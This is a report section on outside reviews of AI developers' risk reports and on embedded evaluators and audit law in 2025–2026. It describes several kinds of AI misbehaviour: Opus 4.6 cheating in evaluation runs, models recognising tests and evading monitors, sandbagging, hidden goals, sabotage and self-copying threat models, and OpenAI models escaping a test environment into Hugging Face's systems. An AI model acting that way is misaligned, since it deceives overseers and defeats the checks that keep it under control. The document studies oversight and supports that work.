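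METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. Anthropic's February argument about sabotage relied partly on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had limited ability in long software tasks, the kind of ability METR measures. For such a claim, overestimating the model's time horizon errs on the side of caution because it overstates the model's ability.

### Which errors matter for safety

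| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath | METR's time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Author's own check, after progress slowed | Audit by OpenAI, which had recommended it | Author's own AI-assisted review | Not disclosed |
| **Detection lag** | 18 months | At least 8 months | About 10 months for the hardest problems, longer for the rest | At most about a year |
| **Correction lag** | Not known | Not known | About a month from the first notice | Not known |
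| **Effect on scores** | Strict tests lowered them, leaked answers raised them | Strict tests lowered them, lenient tests raised them | Lowered them | Raised the 50% horizons of strong models |

These lags look short beside the decades at Oroville Dam, but the tests are too new to have had longer ones.

When a developer argues that a model is too weak to do harm, errors that lower its scores are more dangerous than errors that raise them. FrontierMath's errors lowered scores, although nobody has shown that a safety claim depended on them. The SWE-bench errors are harder to allow for because they pushed scores in both directions. A developer that adjusted scores upward to allow for overly strict tests might only have added to the inflation from leaked answers.

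OpenAI and Epoch AI both used AI models to look for faults, and OpenAI says such faults are easier to detect now than even a short time ago. But the AI agents that checked SWE-bench Pro missed problems that human engineers noticed. The agents identified lenient tests as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, less than half the share the engineers found.

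## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports, 2025–2026

In August 2025 Anthropic began sharing some of its confidential safety evidence with METR so METR could review Anthropic's risk reports and publish an opinion. A separate group reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case using little more than the published paper.

### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic's first risk report covered possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It listed nine ways a model acting on its own could help cause a catastrophe, such as weakening safety research, hiding a backdoor in code or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic rated the risk very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

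METR began its review on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small team the draft report with and without the planned redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated 28 October, ten weeks later. Anthropic released the report and the review together.

METR also received a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. It then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions its judgement would rest on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and explain why. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability before testing, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test. METR could not publish the answers, but it followed up on five subjects, including the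 accuracy of Anthropic's monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle.

One of those follow-ups exposed a mistake. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing about misbehaviour may learn to misbehave without writing about it, which makes its reasoning much less useful for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report before publication and later described in a system card how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models.

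METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what its employees believed, so it asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can't know about everything on the checklist.

### Minor, significant and critical issues

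METR sorts its objections into those about analytical rigour (whether the reasoning supports the claim) and those about the adequacy of the information (whether the evidence is clear and reasonably complete). It then grades each objection by its effect on the report's main conclusion.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the main conclusion |
| Significant | Creates real doubt about a claim or part of one, but does not affect the main conclusion |
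| Critical | Likely to affect the main conclusion |

An earlier draft of the pilot review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of these 12 are new, so the number of original issues Anthropic addressed is larger than the drop in the total.

The most important remaining objection concerned Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not hide a bad motive for long, because it would have to work out how to do so without any written reasoning. METR replied that a model may not need to plan to leave a motive unmentioned, since training could make it a habit. Recognising a test may be just as simple. If so, a model that is poor at covert reasoning on complex tasks could still behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

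METR also gave little weight to an exercise in which Anthropic's auditors found a fault that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The fault was broad, common and easy to trigger, so the exercise was too easy to show much about whether the auditors would notice a subtle or rare one. The laboratory that tested chlorpyrifos on rats had failed an equivalent test when it did not detect the harm done by lead.

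Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

### Claude Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave METR the *Sabotage Risk Report* for its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic revised the report by 3 March. On 12 March, METR published separate reviews of the two versions, which lets readers see what changed. METR (2026) recommends the review of the February version because it shows what METR thought of the report as Anthropic first supplied it.

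METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and replies to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it wrote that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests.

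One reason was that those tests relied on scenarios METR expected the model to recognise as artificial. Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or how it affected the model's behaviour. While measuring time horizons, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had not checked the two models in the same way, but the cheating made it suspect that Anthropic's tests had missed other problems.

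METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic had not directly measured how well the model could reason without readable text after training to bring out that ability. METR's preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5, with its written reasoning switched off, could sometimes evade a monitor, and METR expected Opus 4.6 to be able to as well.

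METR's agreement rested partly on the fact that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new ability coming to light. This evidence was not in Anthropic's report, and METR would have been less confident without it. It is fairly good evidence about the model's abilities, since many users would have been trying to find them, but weaker evidence about hidden goals, which a careful model might not reveal for months.

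### The experiment with undisclosed problems

Anthropic's evidence for its assessment included SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models when told to try. The company called the finding concerning but did not think it undermined the report's conclusions.

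Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. The error was therefore on the cautious side. METR became slightly less worried about the result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR repeated the point in its review of the March version, so Anthropic's revision evidently did not settle it. The public learned of the problem from METR, about a month after the report. METR did not describe the fault or say who found it, so outsiders can't tell whether other tests share it.

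METR learned in the same way that Anthropic's automated scan had failed to run on 4% of training exercises. The scan looked for exercises that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of that 4% by hand and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, which largely reassured METR.

### What Anthropic changed in March

METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists 6 significant issues and 9 minor ones, down from 8 and 15 in the first. Most of the objections METR dropped were about Anthropic's explanations. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic did not clearly state which abilities a model would need for sabotage, and that it looked for the origin of harmful goals mainly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, although they could arise at other stages of training.

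All three significant objections to the claim about hidden goals remained. Anthropic could clarify an argument in the six days between METR's draft and the revised report, but it would have needed new experiments to show how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its staff's use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, instead of about 10%. If monitors check a random tenth of sessions, they have about a 27% chance of checking at least one session of a sabotage attempt that spans three, and they must then recognise the sabotage.

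### The survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates research as very low. Most of its tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

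On 6 March, METR started reviewing the "Risks from automated R&D" section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic supplied the survey questions, summaries of its later conversations with respondents, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) appeared in May, 9 to 14 weeks after the report.

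Five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Three had called such a replacement likely, and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But even a friendly follow-up biases the result if it goes only to people who gave alarming answers, because any misreading of the question by the other 11 would have gone unnoticed.

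One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. METR called the published result inaccurate. The result should have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one had not answered directly.

METR had missed the miscount in March, when it reviewed the sabotage report, which cited the same survey. It wrote then that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It found the error only when it looked again with details of the follow-up conversations.

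The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. Sixteen such answers can't show that a risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording may have influenced the answers too. Employees could see from the survey's title and first line that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's experiments on programmers' productivity had also led it to doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

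METR found two gaps in the argument itself that better survey answers would not have fixed. First, Anthropic had considered only whether AI could fully automate research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction. Second, Anthropic had assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, so that ruling out the first would cover the rest. METR thought this was likely but wanted to see an argument for it.

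### A conclusion without enough support

METR judged that the original report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible account of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

Some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic published the report in February. A developer has to decide how to use a model and whether to release it before it has months of experience with the model, so later evidence can show that the decision turned out well but can't have justified it. Haddon-Cave criticised similar reasoning about the Nimrod's long flying record.

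METR still graded none of its objections as critical. Its scale measures whether an objection would change the conclusion, and outside evidence had already persuaded METR that the conclusion was right. Without that evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and graded some issues as critical if the replies were inadequate. The grades alone therefore don't show the review's most important finding, which is that METR's agreement relied on outside evidence.

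METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, but Anthropic had not yet updated the public report when the review came out. METR published a second version of the review, written as if Anthropic had made the correction, which listed one fewer significant issue and one fewer minor issue. The objections to the survey's design and to the wider argument remained.

| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated research section |
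|---|---|---|---|
| **Review published** | 28 October 2025 | 12 March 2026 | May 2026 |
| **Wait after the report** | None | About 4 weeks | 9–14 weeks |
| **Significant issues, before and after revision** | 6, then 3 | 8, then 6 | 5, then 4 |
| **Minor issues, before and after revision** | 17, then 9 | 15, then 9 | 4, then 3 |
| **METR's view of the risk** | Agreed it was very low | Agreed it was very low | Agreed it was very low |
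| **METR's view of the support** | Enough for the main conclusion | Several weak subclaims | Inadequate |

The issue counts don't measure the reports' quality. In its third review, METR covered one section of a longer report and found fewer faults than in the other two reviews, but they were more damaging.

### Checking what was blacked out

Readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether a company removed a trade secret or an inconvenient fact. METR therefore asked how much Anthropic had redacted from the two sabotage reports, whether the company's stated reasons were true, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements.

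In the pilot report, Anthropic redacted technical details of how it trained its models, filtered their data and compared one generation with the next. METR accepted these redactions but asked for a summary of the removed material on differences in ability between models, and Anthropic added one.

The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic said four were made to protect intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

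Some of the more revealing information, including the flawed SHADE-Arena experiments and the incomplete scan, reached METR through private messages from Anthropic rather than in the redacted passages. METR did not assess whether the report should have included everything Anthropic shared this way. It also did not assess the unpublished evidence behind the section on automated research, which had no specific redactions for it to comment on. Readers can see that a passage has been redacted, but they can't notice evidence that a company never mentioned.

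### DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is in.
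2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett. They came from the governance taskforce of a volunteer-style research programme, a London university and the nonprofit SaferAI. Each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, or about four person-months between them. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers worked from public material.

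Each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down concerns, so that group discussion would not steer everyone towards the same ones. Two of them then went through every step of the argument, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. The team also built "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case was not good enough to justify using the model.

Barrett and colleagues mainly criticised the first step of DeepMind's argument. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do such harm. It cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI with human employees.

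They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases a single bad change passed through a trusted channel and the ordinary controls failed to stop it, without anyone at the company needing exceptional stealth.

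CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which for financial losses meant more than $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as significant harm to humanity, and by that standard it could argue that even the CrowdStrike failure was too small to count.

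Both cases were also accidents, whereas a saboteur would have to find a harmful change that looks innocent. That takes some knowledge of the system and its controls, though not necessarily the stealth of the most skilled humans. The examples therefore undermine the claim that severe harm always requires exceptional stealth, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause such harm.

If stealth is unnecessary, a model's poor results on stealth tests no longer support the argument, which then depends entirely on the model's lack of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues thought the tests gave moderate support for the claim that models do not reliably show the behaviours tested. They found only weak support for the claim the argument needs, that the model lacks situational awareness in real use. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance.

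The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and releasing its tests. They could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. If it was only research, some of their complaints, such as the lack of a full description of the system and its users, are less serious, but the gap in the first step still matters. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

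### What confidential access added

Barrett and colleagues found a poorly supported premise using only a public paper, and METR could have made many of its objections to Anthropic's reasoning without confidential access. That access mattered most for finding factual errors. Without it, METR would not have learned about the pressure on the chain of thought, the problems with SHADE-Arena or the employee who never directly answered the survey question.

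Anthropic's answers to METR's questions also led METR to withdraw three mistaken objections to the first Opus 4.6 report. Barrett and colleagues had no such help from DeepMind. When DeepMind's paper did not include a hazard analysis, they could not tell whether DeepMind had never done one or had not published it, and they spent part of their time building their own.

Neither group fully re-analysed the developer's data. METR combined Anthropic's answers with results from its own tests, but mostly did not repeat Anthropic's experiments. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic instead tested each other's models. New tests depend less on the developer's word, and a competitor has the expertise and a motive to find faults. However, because the two companies examined models rather than the written arguments about them, their tests could reveal behaviour that a developer had missed but could not have uncovered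 the miscounted survey.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next full risk report came out in mid-August 2026 and described the situation as of 15 July. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could demand an outside review of the report. It had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged the trust to request one for the next report at least.

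METR reviewed two parts of the report anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026, about nine weeks after the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they used only the internal version of the report.

The second review was much more thorough. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review appeared on 5 November, about twelve weeks after the report. METR agreed that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic had reported in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice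 as fast.

This disagreement may matter more in practice than METR's earlier ones. An early-warning threshold is useful only if it prompts action before the risk becomes high, so a company can correctly judge that the risk is still low but recognise the warning too late. By the time METR published, its judgement was almost four months behind the models it described.

The report's third subject was chemical and biological weapons, and nobody appears to have published an outside review of that section by the end of 2026. A review would have been useful because Anthropic had changed its threshold for new weapons from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reported Anthropic's view that its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

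SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carries out narrow reviews for Anthropic but needs the company's permission to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An unpublished review may therefore exist.

### Who controls the review

METR's staff do not work for Anthropic, so their reviews count as independent under this report's definition. But Anthropic decided what to show METR, and both the reviews and the risk reports changed as the two organizations exchanged drafts. Barrett and colleagues chose their own subject and did not need DeepMind's cooperation, though they depended on its decision to publish.

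METR had more control over the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which it did its own assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. An assessor who starts with the risk, rather than a company's account of it, is less likely to accept that company's choice of what to discuss.

Financial independence is harder to judge. METR did not disclose in its October 2025 or March 2026 review whether Anthropic had paid for the work. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is sensible, but outsiders need to see the payment terms to know whether an evaluator meets it.

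Publication rights were the clearest weakness. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic read each review before it came out. In the pilot, both sides informally understood that Anthropic was reading the review to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. For the March and May reviews, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. The only redaction was in March, when METR reworded its description of a minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's.

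A veto can matter even if it is never used, because a reviewer may soften criticism to avoid a veto. METR says Anthropic's review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone in the pilot. In March and May, Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports. This was a useful safeguard because outsiders would have had reason to ask why if a review had not appeared.

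Anthropic kept its veto over the lightweight review published on 20 October 2026. Five days earlier, it had announced that it would give six METR staff nearly the same access as employees and let METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the change followed researchers' concerns that laboratories could influence reviews by limiting publication and controlling information.

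The right to publish does not enable reviewers to verify what a company tells them. In the pilot, METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models, which helped to show how similar the models were. It also relied on Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a sabotage-related breach of its safety policy. A company that wanted to mislead METR could have given false answers to many of its questions, and one employee interview would have been unlikely to expose them.

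## Embedded evaluators, auditors and disclosure law for AI, 2025–2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports using documents and answers that Anthropic chose to supply. Two proposals from 2026 would give outsiders much more access. One would have auditors check a company's safety claims against its private records, and the other would have evaluators work inside the company. By late November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with outside evaluators, but on very different terms.

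### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify what leading AI developers claim about safety and security, and judge each company's practices against regulations, its own policies and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because a test of one model can't show whether the company guards it well.

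The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which show how far the auditors had to take the company's word. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced developers to soon reach level 2, which requires more private information and a view of risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

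A level would give readers a quick idea of how much an audit can support, but it would not show which claim was weak. METR did show this when it explained that it could not check Anthropic's estimates of computing power.

Auditors' access would depend on the level of the audit, and could include the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. A few of the auditors might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, or an AI system might summarise it for them, though the summaries would also need checking.

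Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and contracts to include standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Under their proposal, people would have to wait before moving from an auditor to an AI company or the reverse. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

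The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full text. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true. This rule would have given Boeing and the FAA a clear reason to reassess MCAS when Boeing made it more powerful.

Staff at organisations that would probably do the audits helped write the proposal. These organisations include METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for scheming) and Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory). Their staff know the practical difficulties well, but they also have an interest in more demand for audits.

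### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside an AI developer with access close to an employee's. METR tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late for some dangers, because a model can do harm inside the company long before the public can use it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures and controls.

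Evaluators who see only a finished model can miss changes that happened during its training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model. During one stage of its training, the rate at which it wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may also start to scheme during training and then stop writing down the reasoning that would reveal it. Evaluators with access to versions saved during training could notice such changes and look for their causes.

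Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with three subjects:

- whether the company's monitors cover what its AI agents do, and whether staff act on the alerts
- whether agents can get around the restrictions on them
- whether models behave as their developers intend throughout training and use, and whether the methods that keep them in line will work on more capable models

Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. They could use the company's systems, question its staff and read its records, then compare what they learned from each. If an evaluator read in a document that monitors covered every agent, they could ask the engineers who run the monitors whether this was true, then try to get an agent past the monitors. A company that refused a request would have to give the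 evaluators a specific reason.

The assessments would be continuous, and the evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish its plans for each recommendation, with regular updates.

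Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and fees that depend on what they find. Under their proposal, serious concerns would go first to a named senior employee and then to the board. They would eventually add a government body for concerns the board failed to deal with, but they expect this to be hard to arrange while the assessments are voluntary.

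### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

On-site inspection is routine in some older industries. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each US nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at the banks it supervises that have more than $500 billion in assets. US meat plants may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

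Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside to notice dangerous risk-taking in time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect.

The main difference between embedded AI evaluators and government inspectors is legal power. Resident inspectors and bank examiners work for the government, so the companies they inspect can't replace or refuse them. AI companies choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. A meat plant has to stop slaughtering if its inspector leaves, while an AI company can keep training models without its evaluators.

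Embedded evaluators are more independent than the Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA, because the company they check doesn't employ them. But anyone who works beside the same people for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Government supervisors reduce this risk by rotating their staff or restricting the jobs they can take afterwards. Some senior US bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

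### From promise to access

The promises to host evaluators followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. They had two days there at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

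The investigators could not question the model involved. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting evaluators with "ongoing access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". In the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

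Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, largely fulfils Amodei's promise. METR's six evaluators have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, but Anthropic encourages its staff to treat the evaluators like colleagues who work on alignment. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

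METR has the highest of three tiers of access and can publish without approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without approval but receive less information. The lowest tier is for narrow questions. SecureBio, which is in that tier, still needs permission to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares two of these arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

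| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| **Length** | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| **Contact with staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
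| **Publication** | No veto, narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged this is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an independent checker.

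Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It will report publicly which requests for more access OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, it cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit, since one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators is to examine models that the public can't test.

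Each Transluce evaluator also needs OpenAI's approval in advance. There is a precedent in nuclear safeguards, where countries have to consent to the individual inspectors the IAEA sends. But those inspectors work under an international system, while OpenAI can decide not to renew Transluce's six-week pilot.

The rule on conversations with staff is more troubling. Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that may embarrass it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

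Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

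OpenAI's first phase is useful external testing, but it is less than Altman had promised. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements differ, but it does not explain this shortfall. Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a developer could offer much broader access.

By December 2026 the companies had granted access and signed agreements, but apparently no embedded team had issued a report. Anthropic had evaluators at work 33 days after Amodei's promise. OpenAI took 65 days to announce its assessors, and Transluce was not due to start until early December, so its six weeks of work would run into January 2027.

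METR published two reports in November on how fast Anthropic is developing AI. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that this work began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluators.

### What the rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and have connected their evaluators to it. Rules in Europe, California and Illinois impose some firmer duties, which Charnock and colleagues quote.

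| Rule | What the developer must do | Who outside the company is involved |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Ensure that qualified outsiders evaluate its models | Independent external evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summary |
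| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a safety framework that explains its use of third parties, and hire an auditor every year | An independent auditor, who checks compliance |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Work with external auditors or evaluators | Auditors or evaluators |

The EU code binds only companies that sign it. Its requirement covers tests of models, which an outsider could carry out well without examining the developer's argument that the risk is low.

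Under California's provision on internal use, officials receive a summary but not the data behind it. OpenAI also publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's requirement for a public account of how the company manages catastrophic risks.

Illinois has the clearest requirement for an outside check, but the audit covers only compliance with the law. A company could publish a framework, follow it and still be wrong about how dangerous its model is. British railway audits had the same limitation before the Ladbroke Grove crash.

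None of the duties in the table requires anyone to correct a published error by a set date. Regular checks can shorten the delay, but only if they cover errors in earlier reports. If an error appears at a random time of year, the next annual audit is six months away on average, and the next quarterly report about six weeks away. If the first check misses the error, the delay grows by a year with annual audits or three months with quarterly reports. Charnock and colleagues' plan would help because the quarterly reports would list every recommendation the company had not yet dealt with.

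Lawsuits can also expose private records, as they did with Monsanto's emails. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Evaluation also depends on people who are willing to report problems. Charnock and colleagues want each agreement to let individual evaluators take serious concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. The developer's staff also need to feel safe speaking up. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. thezvi warns that, whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other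 employees from speaking to assessors.

### Objections and replies

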